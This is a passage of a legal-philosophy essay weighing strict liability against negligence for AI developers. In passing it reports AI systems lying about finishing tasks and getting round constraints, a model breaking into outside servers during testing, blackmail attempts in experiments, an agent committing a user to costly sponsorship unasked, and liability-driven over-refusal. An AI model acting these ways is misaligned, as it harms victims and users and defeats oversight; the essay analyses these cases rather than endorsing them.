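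A small developer raises the same problem. Suppose a laboratory with ten customers runs an agent that could damage computers anywhere in the world. The laboratory earns little and can spread almost none of its losses among so few customers. If liability depended on gains or on the ability to spread losses, the laboratory would be less liable than a rich company that ran the same agent more safely. Bramwell would say that the agent should not run if the laboratory cannot pay for the damage it causes. That is a more sensible answer, but it follows from the danger and the lack of funds, and would apply equally to a hobbyist who ran the same agent.

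Developers who publish a model's weights for free cannot cover the cost of liability by raising a price. The gains go to everyone who downloads the model and to cloud companies that charge for running it, though the developer may also gain indirectly, for example by attracting staff or taking customers from a rival. Keating would look at how far these parties form a single enterprise in practice, whatever their legal relationship. He treats the refining, transport and sale of petrol as one enterprise even when many small firms take part, because contracts connect them and costs can pass along the chain. Free release largely breaks that chain, since a developer cannot collect money from someone who copied its weights and never contacted it again. A government could collect the money instead, for example by taxing the computing power on which people run such models. But anyone who thinks a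 university should be liable for harm from dangerous weights it released for free needs a reason other than the university's profits.

### Sending part of the bill to the public

If people should bear losses in proportion to their gains, the public has a reason to pay for some of the losses caused by a technology that benefits almost everyone. American judges have accepted this reasoning for some public services. Keating cites a 1991 decision in which the Supreme Court of California held that the community should bear the costs when police officers abuse their authority, because the community benefits so much from police work. Developers who expect AI to cure diseases could make a similar argument for a publicly supported compensation fund.

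The argument is weaker for a private company. Most useful businesses benefit people who never pay them. The quarry's stone, for example, might end up in a public road. If such benefits justified moving part of the loss to taxpayers, they would do so for nearly every industry. The public also chose to have a police force and can vote to change it, but it did not choose to have a company test hacking agents. And developers can point mostly to benefits they expect in the future, while a victim needs the money now. It would be fairer to wait until benefits such as cures arrive before reducing what developers owe.

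A fund could instead take its money from the people who use AI. The United States does something like this for vaccines, which occasionally injure someone but also protect many people who don't get them. Since 1988, a tax on each dose, now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, has paid for a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. A small charge on paid access to AI models would work similarly. It fits the benefit principle better than general taxation does, because Keating objects to spreading losses across people whose activities had nothing to do with the accident.

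Either kind of fund would leave out some of the people at risk if it paid only residents of the country that set it up. An AI agent can damage a hospital's computers in a country where few people use the developer's models and none own its shares. The hospital's patients have the strongest claim under the benefit principle, since they bore the risk and got almost none of the gain, but they would have no vote on the fund and might have no right to claim from it.

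## Is causing harm enough to make a careful person answerable for it?

Suppose a man keeps dynamite in his shed, and it explodes and destroys his neighbour's greenhouse. Some legal scholars think that causing the damage is reason enough to make him pay. On their view, it does not matter whether he profited from the dynamite or whether the neighbour was exposing him to a similar risk. If they are right, a university could be liable for harm from a dangerous AI model it gave away.

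According to Open Casebook's *Liability for Unintentional Harms*, most modern lawyers would want some evidence of carelessness as well as proof that the person caused the harm, although the modern law of accidents goes back only to the mid-nineteenth century.

### Four ways to cause harm

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This test excludes almost no one, because the greenhouse would also have survived without the dynamite's manufacturer or the man's parents. Judges therefore add a second test, often whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, which brings the standard close to negligence again.

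The American law professor Richard Epstein wanted a test that did not depend on foresight. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), he started from the way people ordinarily describe accidents and found four patterns:

- force: A hit B;
- fright: A frightened B, who got hurt as a result;
- compulsion: A forced B to hit C;
- dangerous conditions: A created a dangerous condition, and it harmed B.

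The man who hit a bystander with a stick while separating two dogs fits the first pattern exactly, although the Massachusetts court would not make him pay without proof of fault. Most activities now subject to strict liability fit the last pattern better. Epstein's dangerous conditions include things that store a lot of energy and need only a small push to release it, such as dynamite or a full reservoir. They also include things left in a precarious position, such as a flowerpot on a window ledge, and defective things, such as a car with bad brakes.

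A victim whose injury fits one of these patterns has a claim, even if the defendant was careful, unless the defendant has a good defense, such as that the victim was trespassing.

The patterns are harder to apply to Sandra Ladra, whose case Abbas describes. In 2011 a magnitude 5.7 earthquake shook her house in Oklahoma and toppled the chimney. Falling rocks injured her legs so badly that she needed a knee replacement, and she sued several companies that were fracking nearby. Nobody had hit her, and the energy had been in the ground long before the companies arrived. Epstein could say that they released it, but ordinary language wouldn't help a court much in deciding whether they did, and it would need evidence from seismologists.

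Epstein argues that people who cause harm should pay for it because they act for their own benefit. When an act goes wrong and hurts someone else, the person who acted should treat the loss as if it had fallen on him. Excusing him because he was careful would let him "keep the benefits of his own actions" and leave a stranger to bear the loss. Abbas traces this argument to Bramwell. It is close to the benefit principle, but Epstein applies it to individuals as well as companies, and it doesn't require anyone to work out how much the defendant gained.

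### Honoré's bet

Tony Honoré, a legal scholar at Oxford, argued instead in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988, reprinted in *Responsibility and Fault*, 1999) that people are responsible for the results of what they do simply because they did it. This is usually called outcome responsibility, and it does not imply blame. Someone who bumps into a stranger and makes her drop her shopping ought to apologise and help pick it up, even if he was looking where he was going.

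Honoré compared acting to betting, because we choose what to do without fully controlling how it turns out. When it turns out well, we get the credit even if we were lucky, as a footballer does when a shot goes in off a defender's knee. Honoré thought that people who take credit for good outcomes must also accept responsibility for bad ones. He considered this fair because it applies to everyone and because people with normal abilities win more often than they lose. It would be unfair to someone who lacked the capacity to act successfully, such as a very young child.

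He also thought we could hardly do without it. If nothing that depended partly on luck counted as a person's own doing, nobody could claim to have written a book or raised a family, and it would be hard to say what anyone's life had consisted of.

An obvious objection is that a gambler can stay away from the casino, but nobody can avoid acting. A *Book Review* of Honoré's collection infers that we are always intervening in the world, by what we do or fail to do, and so are always responsible for something. Honoré didn't think we owed compensation for every bad outcome, which would be intolerable. Outcome responsibility might call for an apology, an explanation or some help, but he thought the law needed a further reason to make someone pay. That reason is usually fault. For strict liability, he required special danger, meaning that the conduct carries an unusual risk of harming other people.

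Under this condition, the man with the stick would owe only an apology, but the man with the dynamite would have to replace the greenhouse. The condition makes Honoré's theory much narrower than Epstein's, and closer to the law. So even Honoré, one of the best-known defenders of the idea that we own our outcomes, does not think causing harm is enough for strict legal liability. On his view, the reason to make the person who caused the harm pay is the special danger of what he did.

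### Should the loss stay where it fell?

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the United States Supreme Court, argued in 1881 that the law should leave an accidental loss where it falls unless there is a good reason to move it. He reasoned that moving it costs money and, if neither party was at fault, only shifts the loss from one innocent person to another. Abbas notes that Holmes approvingly quoted Chief Justice Nelson of New York, who wrote that an injury ordinary care could not prevent "is but the misfortune of the sufferer". Holmes also thought the public benefits when people are active. If causing harm were enough for liability, he could not see why the law should require the defendant to have acted at all.

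Epstein and Honoré would reply that there is a reason to move the loss, because the defendant caused it. Somebody's blasting threw the rock onto the neighbour's leg, unlike a meteorite, which nobody sends. A court that refuses to help the neighbour is still deciding which of two innocent people will bear the loss, and it is choosing the one who did nothing. Holmes's point about cost still holds. If it takes $60 of lawyers' time to move $100 of loss, we should want something more than a slight preference for the victim. But this is a reason to ignore small accidents or make claims cheaper, and it doesn't show that a careful blaster owes nothing.

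The economist Ronald Coase raised a deeper problem in 1960, using an old English case. A confectioner had used noisy machinery for years before the doctor next door built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen wall and complained that he couldn't work there. Coase pointed out that the problem required both the machinery and the consulting room. Since both men caused the harm, he thought it more useful to ask which of them could end it at less cost.

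Epstein replies that ordinary descriptions of harm aren't symmetrical in this way. We say that a rock hit a roof, not that the roof hit the rock, although both had to be there. This seems right, though limited, and it also explains why we wouldn't say that a company with weak passwords broke into its own servers, even though Anthropic's model could not have got in without those passwords.

The reply is less helpful when both parties are moving. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued in 1988 that strict liability for all harm is impossible for roughly this reason. Suppose two careful drivers collide at a junction, and one car needs $10,000 of repairs and the other $2,000. Each driver has hit the other, so under strict liability each owes the other the cost of repairs. This only swaps their losses. The driver with $10,000 of damage receives $10,000 and pays $2,000, so he is $2,000 worse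 off after repairing his car, while the other driver is $10,000 worse off.

To decide between the drivers, a judge has to know something besides who caused the harm, such as who had the right of way. Epstein allows drivers to argue about that, but then traffic rules rather than causation decide the case. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, he returned to Perry's critique and maintained that strict liability based on a rigorous idea of causation is neither logically impossible nor unworkable. He may be right that judges could make it work with enough rules about who has a right to be where, but those rules would need some basis other than causation.

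This objection matters much less for blasting, because the houses it damages don't move. The Third Restatement gives "exclusive causation" as one of six reasons for the traditional kinds of strict liability, meaning roughly that the victim contributed nothing to the accident. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, finds the other five plausible but calls this one highly problematic. Coase's argument gives some reason to agree, since the damage also depended on someone building a house near the quarry. A safer claim is that only one of the parties did anything dangerous, which is Honoré's condition.

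### Freedom to act

The legal philosophers Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein object that strict liability protects the victim from any harm other people might do but gives no weight to their interest in being free to act. Under negligence, each person has to take reasonable care and is then free to act. Ripstein regards this as a fair way for equals to divide the risks of living together.

Gardner's *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts* (2001) opens with a version of the objection from the legal theorist Alan Brudner. Brudner says strict liability leaves people with no right to act in ways that happen to injure others. Since any action might injure somebody, it seems nobody would have a right to do anything.

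That doesn't follow. A man with a duty not to hit bystanders may still carry a stick, and if his only duty is to pay the people he hits, he may swing it too. Strict liability makes people pay for the harm some actions cause without banning those actions. But Weinrib and Ripstein could answer that a man who faces a $100,000 bill whenever he is unlucky in separating two dogs, and who can't get insurance, may reasonably feel less free to leave his house. Their objection seems to me the best one against Epstein, because his rule covers everything people do. It has little force against Honoré, because people can live full lives without blasting rock or training a frontier model.

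The last objection is Perry's, who argues that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he could have foreseen and avoided it. Suppose a healthy driver has a heart attack without warning, and his car knocks down a cyclist. It seems odd to call this something he did, let alone something he should pay for. The philosopher Thomas Nagel similarly thought that strict liability might be useful in law but seemed irrational as a moral position.

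Several philosophers have defended responsibility without fault against this kind of objection. In *No Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) rejects, at least for bad outcomes, the suggestion that because an unforeseen accident can defeat any effort, we should answer only for our efforts. He observes that it can be right to risk something that it would be wrong to choose. For example, a surgeon may risk a patient's death to save her life, but may not choose her death. Gardner replies that blameless acts can have unwelcome moral consequences for the person who did them. *Strict Moral Liability* (2019) argues that strict liability exists in morality as well as in law.

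The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example, a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console him, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse than a passer-by who saw it happen. Our reaction is good evidence that people remain connected to the harm they cause without fault. It is weaker evidence that they should pay for that harm, because the driver's sorrow doesn't impose a large financial loss on anyone, as liability can.

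A better reply is that negligence is hard to avoid too. Keating, in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, cites a 1970 American government study, also used by Honoré, of drivers in Washington. Those it counted as "good" had gone five years without an accident, yet they made at least nine errors in an average five minutes. Nobody can drive for years without making mistakes, and almost all mistakes are harmless. A driver who looks away for a second when a child steps into the road may have to pay an enormous sum, while thousands of others who looked away that morning pay nothing. Someone who thinks it unfair to make people pay for bad luck should be unhappy with negligence liability too.

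Perry's objection also depends on what a person must be able to avoid. The blaster can avoid all injuries by not blasting, even though care alone would not prevent them all, and he knows before he starts that blasting sometimes hurts people. This argument works reasonably well for unusual dangers that people take on by choice, but not as a general defence of strict liability, since everyone could avoid running people over by not driving. Rylands is a borderline case, since he knew that reservoirs sometimes burst but not that his stood over a mine.

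So the arguments about freedom and control refute the claim that causing harm is always enough to make someone answerable, but they are much weaker against Honoré's narrower claim. They also leave open whether a blaster who hurts someone despite taking every precaution has done wrong or merely owes compensation.

### Bears, dogs and agents

In all these examples the harm follows fairly directly from something a person did. A frontier developer might say its case is different, because an agent that breaks into someone's server is carrying out a plan that nobody at the company chose.

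The keeper of a bear could say the same, but he would still be liable. The Second Restatement explains his liability on the ground that he has "created a danger not normal to the locality". Simons complains that explanations like this come close to repeating the rule. A supporter of outcome responsibility can give a better one. When harm comes about through a sane adult's decision, the victim has someone else to hold responsible. When a bear mauls somebody, the victim has only the keeper, because a bear can't understand the law, apologise or pay. The keeper is in that position because he chose to keep a bear.

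That reasoning fits AI agents well. An agent has no money, and no court can make it pay. In one respect a developer is more closely connected to its agent's behaviour than a keeper is to his bear's, because the keeper did not give the bear its character. Ramakrishnan quotes a May 2026 METR report in which AI companies said they had seen models get round constraints and lie to users about finishing tasks. METR inferred that this came from training methods that can reward a model for exploiting flaws in its grading. A keeper who had accidentally taught his bear to open doors would be in a similar position. Other experiments, in which models attempted blackmail or murder in invented situations, are more disputed. A California law, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence.

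It is not always clear who the keeper of an AI system is. Under the Third Restatement, both the owner and the possessor of a wild animal are strictly liable. A company that runs a research model on its own computers both owns and possesses it. If the company publishes the weights, it is more like someone who breeds a wild animal and gives it to a stranger in another country, except that the stranger can make many copies of the model. When a customer runs an agent on the developer's computers, both the customer and the developer could arguably count as its keeper.

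The law makes a dog's owner strictly liable only if he knew that the dog was dangerous, but it makes a bear's owner strictly liable regardless, because it treats all bears as dangerous. A court could treat AI agents either way. Under the bear rule, a developer couldn't avoid strict liability by showing that its model behaved perfectly in every test. Under the dog rule, the developer would be strictly liable once it had seen the model misbehave. The British results fit the dog rule a little better, since nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one model, but that rule would also give developers a reason not to look closely for misbehavior.

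The mink farmer lost because strict liability didn't cover the kind of harm he had suffered, and the same limit can apply to harm caused by a bear. The Second Restatement gives the example of a tame bear that escapes and falls asleep on a road, where a careful driver hits it in the dark. The driver has to prove negligence to recover from the bear's keeper. Similarly, if an escaped AI agent only used up so much of a company's bandwidth that its website slowed down, the company might have no strict liability claim.

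Under the Third Restatement, people who approach a wild animal to get some benefit from it cannot rely on strict liability. This presumably includes a vet who treats a tiger. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent deleted the files of the business that hired it, the business would need another basis for its claim, but a stranger whose files the agent deleted could rely on strict liability.

The biggest difference is that agents take instructions. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts divide liability based on how the user and the system interacted. Yao's main example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

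Yao would have a court check the agent's log to see whether a chain of steps connects the harmful act to the user's goal, whether the user had permitted that kind of act, and whether the agent asked for confirmation before doing anything drastic. The sponsorship was a means to what the man wanted, but he had never approved it. Yao therefore thinks the developer might be liable for letting an agent make such commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval. The man would bear part of the loss if he had knowingly let the agent act without restrictions.

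If an agent has drifted away from anything the user asked for, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic". An employer is normally liable for what employees do at work, but not if one of them takes the delivery van to visit a friend and hits someone. Yao would release the user when an agent drifts like this and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product. The result is sensible, but the comparison doesn't quite support it. The employer is released because the victim can sue the driver, whereas the victim of a drifting agent can't sue the agent. A bear is a better comparison for drift, because its keeper is liable whatever the bear was doing, but it doesn't fit a booking agent that does roughly what it was told.

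Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that stops short of strict liability: when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim should be able to take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would spare Hugging Face from having to work out what went wrong inside OpenAI. But OpenAI could still win if the jury believed it had been careful, a defense that the keeper of a bear does not have.

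### When the user means harm

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. In another of his examples, a model makes sending e-mails much easier, and a criminal uses it to spread his malware to many more computers. In both cases, the developer helped cause the crime by releasing the model. Ramakrishnan finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely for that reason, and he is surely right, since we don't make a school pay for a burglary committed by a former student.

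Ramakrishnan gives another example, in which the intermediary is only careless. A university takes a copy of a model and trains it further to diagnose rare diseases, but does this badly, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He would hold the university liable, but not the developer unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. He compares this to a rule about manufacturers of non-defective components, whom courts have been reluctant to hold strictly liable when another firm builds the component into a defective product.

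At the other extreme, some people in the AI industry seem to think that developers should never be liable for misuse, a view that Ramakrishnan calls indefensible. Ball (2025) takes a more moderate position in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could choose to have a government-authorised private body certify that they met a heightened standard of care. Certification would be a complete defence to tort claims over their customers' misuse.

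Ball describes frontier AI services as a kind of digital infrastructure, and people who think of AI this way often compare it to electricity. A power company is not liable when a customer uses its current to run a forger's printing press, and telephone and internet companies are in much the same position. The comparison suits the e-mail tool well. It suits an agent less well if the agent finds the hole in a bank's security, writes the code to exploit it and moves the money, because the agent then supplies the know-how for the theft, which electricity cannot do.

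A power company also has no practical way to tell a forger's press from anyone else's. But the safeguards Ball lists for frontier AI include monitoring use for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and he thinks only the developers could take primary responsibility for these. He adds that monitoring is often infeasible once a developer has published the weights. So the comparison with electricity is strongest for published weights, where the developer has least control over later use and misuse may also be hardest to stop.

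None of Yao's four cases involves a user who meant to do harm. Yao's method would presumably make such a user answerable, because his request for the harm would be in the log. Yao also relies on an American rule about people who act together. It makes someone liable for giving a wrongdoer substantial help if he knows what the wrongdoer is doing or is breaching a duty of his own. A developer that carefully screened its users and knew nothing of a user's attack would not be liable under this rule, so the rule supports liability for misuse only when the developer is at fault.

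### Through another person's choice

To test causation, courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Conduct can meet this test even if someone else's deliberate act came between it and the harm. The programming tutor and the burglar's school both meet it, so the test alone is not enough to settle who is answerable.

Honoré's account of causation is more selective. He and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1959 that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat his act as the cause and everything before it as background. Quartz's *Who has ethical responsibility in a driving accident* quotes one of Honoré's examples, in which a motorist carelessly injures a pedestrian and a hospital then gives the pedestrian the wrong treatment. The motorist may well have to answer for the result of that mistake. But if a murderer had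 walked into the ward and shot the patient, we would not say that the motorist had killed him. On this view, the thief who learned to program from a model is the one who caused the theft.

Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. For example, a decorator who leaves a client's front door open may have to pay for what a thief takes. But the decorator is responsible for the result of the thief's choice only because he neglected a duty to lock the door.

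Epstein's compulsion pattern covers harm done by another person only if that person had no real choice, and nobody forced the hacker to act. The dangerous-conditions pattern is more promising. If a man leaves dynamite in a playground and a teenager sets it off, the dynamite was dangerous before the teenager arrived, and the teenager needed little effort or skill to do great damage. A model that could design a new pathogen for anyone who asked might be dangerous in the same way. The programming tutor isn't, since the hacker had to study first and could have learned the same things from a book. A rough test is how much of the destructive power came from the model rather than the user.

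English judges have decided such cases both ways. In *Baker v Snell* (1908), a pub employee set his employer's dog, which he knew was savage, on a housemaid. The Court of Appeal thought the dog's owner could be liable even though the employee had acted deliberately, a decision that later judges criticised. In a 1913 case, somebody maliciously blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, which flooded the offices below. The building's owner was not liable under the rule in *Rylands*. One difference, which fits Epstein's pattern, is that a savage dog is dangerous whoever sets it loose, whereas a washbasin is not dangerous in itself.

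Honoré's idea of a bet also supports holding developers responsible for some misuse. AI companies often take credit when a scientist makes a discovery with one of their models, although the scientist chose the problem and did part of the work. A company that does this cannot say that a user's free choice always breaks its connection to the result. But most people would give the scientist much of the credit, so the attacker should presumably get much of the blame, and partial responsibility is a weak reason to make the developer pay for all the harm. Honoré's condition of special danger would also exclude the programming tutor and the e-mail tool.

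A victim may still want to sue the developer because the attacker has no money or can't be found. This is a good practical reason, but it would apply equally to suing a power company.

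## Does strict liability lead to better decisions than negligence?

Fletcher, Keating and Honoré ask who ought to pay after an accident, while economists who study tort law mostly ask which rule leads people to make better decisions beforehand. On the economists' view, a careful blaster should have to pay for the harm he causes because the prospect of paying will lead him to blast more sensibly. It doesn't matter in itself whether he profited or imposed an unequal risk.

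In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, an early paper on the subject, Shavell (1980) judges decisions by the benefits people get from their activities, minus what they spend on care and the harm that still occurs. He assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that nobody minds risk, and he sets aside who ends up bearing the loss. A rule could therefore do well by this measure while leaving losses with the people least able to bear them.

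### How much care

Judge Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, and courts should apply it to one precaution at a time. The blasting firm's safety barrier cost $1,000 and prevented $5,000 of expected harm. If a second barrier would also cost $1,000 but prevent only another $500 of expected harm because the first is already there, the firm should build only the first.

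A court that knew all this would find the firm negligent if it built no barrier but not if it built one, so under negligence the firm would build one. Under strict liability it would also build one, because a second barrier would cost $1,000 and reduce expected damages by only $500. If courts never made mistakes, the two rules would lead to the same amount of care.

But courts make mistakes, and there are many precautions they never examine. A judge can find out whether a barrier was there, but not how often a driver checked his mirrors. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because it knows a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the accident regardless of what the court knows about cranes, so it has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost. Even Holmes, who thought accidental losses should usually stay where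 they fall, saw this rationale for *Rylands*. He suggested that because a court can examine only so much detail, the safest way to get people to take care may be to put the risk on whoever chooses the precautions.

Uncertainty about what a court will decide can make people too careful as well as careless. A firm that fears being wrongly found negligent may spend more on safety than the safety is worth. The advantage of strict liability here is that it brings spending on safety closer to what the safety is worth, which could sometimes mean less care.

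### How much blasting

Shavell's best-known result is about the activity level, meaning how much blasting a firm does rather than how carefully it blasts. Suppose an activity earns its operator 45 (in thousands of dollars). Without care, it causes 100 of expected harm to strangers. Spending 10 on care cuts the expected harm to 40. The care is worth buying, since it prevents 60 of harm for 10. But the activity isn't worthwhile even with care, because it earns 45 and costs 50 (10 for care plus 40 in expected harm).

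Under negligence, the operator spends 10 on care, owes nothing for the remaining 40 of harm, and nets 35, so it goes ahead and society loses 5. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the 40 as well and would lose 5 itself, so it stops.

Let *b* be the operator's benefit, *x* its spending on care, *h* the size of the harm and *p(x)* the probability of that harm at that level of care. Society does best if the operator chooses the *x* that minimizes *x + p(x)h* and goes ahead only if *b* is larger than that sum. A strictly liable operator pays both parts of the sum, so its best choice is also society's. Under negligence, a careful operator pays only *x* and goes ahead whenever *b* is larger than *x*.

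The same reasoning applies to how often an operator carries out an activity. Suppose a firm could blast at four sites, earning 90, 70, 45 and 20, with the same costs and risks at each as before. Under negligence it blasts at all four, because each earns more than the 10 it spends on care. Under strict liability it blasts only at the first two. Society gains 60 from blasting at those two sites, compared with 25 from blasting at all four.

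Courts rarely fix this by calling the last two blasts negligent. The Third Restatement's commentary notes that negligence claims about a person's entire activity are uncommon, and Shavell thinks this is because judges don't have the information to decide how many miles someone should drive or how many sites a firm should blast.

### A leaking tank car

Judges have used this argument too, though not always in favour of strict liability. In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a railway tank car in Louisiana. The car leaked in a freight yard in the Chicago suburbs. The Northern District of Illinois reported in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987) that 2,000 to 4,000 gallons spilled, about 3,000 people had to leave the area temporarily, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. The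 railway that ran the yard argued that Cyanamid should pay even without proof of negligence. The trial court agreed that shipping the chemical through a residential area was abnormally dangerous.

The federal appeals court disagreed. Its opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (Posner 1990) is probably the best-known judicial statement of the activity-level argument. Richard Posner, a founder of the economic study of law, reasoned that strict liability is useful when more care would not help, because it gives a company a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He thought it would do little good here. The car leaked because it had not been properly maintained or inspected, not because the acrylonitrile had eaten through the tank, and negligence law can deal with that kind of failure. It was also unclear whether sending such cars around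 cities would be safer, since the detours could be longer and the track worse.

On this reasoning, Anthropic's misconfigured test environment closely resembles the badly maintained tank car. But a developer may be able to move a test more easily than a railway can avoid Chicago. The developer can run hacking exercises on computers with no outside connection, use fewer agents, or wait until it can monitor them better. Strict liability is supposed to encourage changes like these, and a court applying negligence might not ask about most of them.

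Ramakrishnan doubts that negligence is so limited. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argues that negligence doctrine has "no purchase" when a model does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because the developer didn't neglect any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court held in *Lance v Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't play without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also looked for a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but found none. The developers all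 claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

He seems right about the decision to release a model, which is a single choice that a jury can understand and condemn. A jury would probably have more trouble deciding that a company should have run 400 agents instead of 700, or trained its next model a year later. Those decisions are more like a driver's choice of how many trips to make, which negligence law has never controlled well.

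### Victims make decisions too

Strict liability can also weaken potential victims' incentives to avoid accidents. Under negligence, a pedestrian knows that careful drivers won't pay if they hit him, so he has a financial reason to wear reflective clothing and avoid pointless walks along dark roads. Under strict liability, he gets compensation as long as no court finds that he was careless himself, and a court may never consider what he was wearing.

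Shavell thinks this matters less than the effect on injurers. Victims usually have fewer precautions to choose from, and someone who could lose a leg has good reason to be careful whatever the liability rule. But he accepts that fear of injury doesn't motivate care when only property is at risk.

This qualification matters for AI agents that break into computers. The victims so far have mostly been organisations, which face little physical danger and can take many precautions, such as using strong passwords, updating software promptly and limiting what each employee can access. Anthropic's model got in partly through weak passwords. A defence based on the victim's own carelessness would cover the worst lapses, but strict liability would still give companies somewhat less reason to protect themselves than negligence does. This concern doesn't apply to a patient whose hospital is attacked,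 because she can do nothing about its passwords.

### Benefits that go to other people

So far, the operator has received all the benefits of its activity. Suppose the activity also produces a benefit of 20 for people who don't pay the operator for it (an externalised benefit). Society would now gain 15 if the activity went ahead, but under strict liability the operator would still lose 5, so it would not go ahead.

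| | Operator's net under negligence | Operator's net under strict liability | Society's net if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit to others | 35 | −5 | −5 |
| Benefit of 20 to others | 35 | −5 | 15 |
| Benefit of 20 to others, plus a subsidy of 20 | 55 | 15 | 15 |

This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI. The legal scholar Keith Hylton had already argued in 2008 that externalised benefits matter to the choice between strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan thinks they matter especially for frontier models, because these are general-purpose technologies, like computers or the internet, whose benefits spread well beyond the people who pay for them. The objection is also a good answer to Bramwell's view that a machine ought to stop if it can't earn enough to cover its damage, because that is true only if its earnings reflect all the good it does.

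Weil claims that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. As the table shows, that isn't true when people other than the developer get some of the benefits. His better argument is that exempting developers from liability for harm is a badly targeted subsidy.

In the example, negligence leads to the right decision only by luck. It lets the operator ignore 40 of harm, in effect a subsidy of 40, whether the activity gives other people 20, 200 or nothing. This subsidy grows with the harm that remains after the operator has taken care. If others gain 20, the activity is worthwhile when the operator's own benefit is above 30. But the operator will go ahead whenever its benefit is above 10 under negligence, which is too often, and only when it is above 50 under strict liability, which is too seldom. Negligence would lead to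 the right decision in every case only if the benefit to others happened to equal the remaining harm of 40.

Ramakrishnan's real-world example is vaccines. He thinks liability, including strict product liability, probably forced some of them off the market or reduced their supply, although they do a great deal of good. He quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that shielding manufacturers from lawsuits had revived the market, with more research, several new vaccines and partly stable prices. This is decent evidence that liability can drive out useful products, but weaker evidence for preferring negligence, because the American fund that compensates people injured by vaccines doesn't make them prove carelessness, and the tax that funds it keeps some of the cost of injuries in the price.

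### Why not just subsidise AI?

Shavell proposes combining strict liability with subsidies to address externalised benefits. In the example, any subsidy above 5 would persuade the operator to go ahead, and a subsidy of 20 would make its profit equal to society's gain. Weil (2024) agrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that benefit the public. He points out that Congress has already set aside billions of dollars for such subsidies.

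The right subsidy is hard to calculate. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could do it even for cars, and the uses of a frontier model are much harder to list. A court choosing a liability rule today also has to consider existing subsidies, which may have little to do with the benefits of the activity it is judging.

His more interesting reply is that a general subsidy would not change what a model refuses to do. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer earns the developer 1 cent and is worth a further 10 cents to the user, and across all users the expected harm is 4 cents an answer. Answering produces a net gain of 7 cents, but a strictly liable developer would lose 3 cents each time, so it would train the model to refuse. Giving the developer a billion dollars a year would make no difference, since it would get the money whether or not the model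 answered. To get the model to answer these questions, the government would have to pay the developer more than 3 cents for each answer, and do something similar for every other useful but slightly risky thing a model can do.

Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for reasonable answers, so the model could answer. Ramakrishnan notices a similar worry in Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, where the company says it wants them to avoid "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". He also thinks liability could affect which markets a developer enters. Many people who use a consumer chatbot have mental health problems, so a developer might decide to sell only to businesses, even if consumers would benefit more.

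This seems to me the strongest argument against strict liability for everything a released model does. It has less force against the narrower doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities, which wouldn't cover medical advice. But the narrower doctrine wouldn't avoid the problem completely. If a user asks for code that could be used to test a network or to attack one, a developer that is strictly liable for attacks has a reason to make the model refuse, even if most people who ask are honest.

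The argument hardly applies to the developer's own experiments, because no customer is refused when a company runs hacking agents internally. The tests may still benefit the public, so strict liability could lead to too few of them. But if a company can get most of the same information from a properly isolated test, liability should mainly push it to isolate the test. Weil argues more generally that the case for exempting AI developers is weak if they can greatly reduce the danger without giving up much of the benefit.

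Ramakrishnan admits that negligence can also discourage useful activities, since trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. But he replies that judges can limit the damage by dismissing weak claims early, or by ruling that a whole category of defendants owes no duty because liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. Judges have much less room to do this under strict liability. This flexibility favours negligence if judges are good at recognising externalised benefits, but Shavell's argument starts from the fact that judges often lack the information to decide whether an activity is worthwhile.

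### When the experts disagree

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to show what a careful developer would have done. This is easy if somebody left a network connection open. It is much harder to show how many weeks of testing a new model needs, or whether one automated monitor is enough for several hundred agents. If the experts disagree, the victim will often lose because the victim has the burden of proof.

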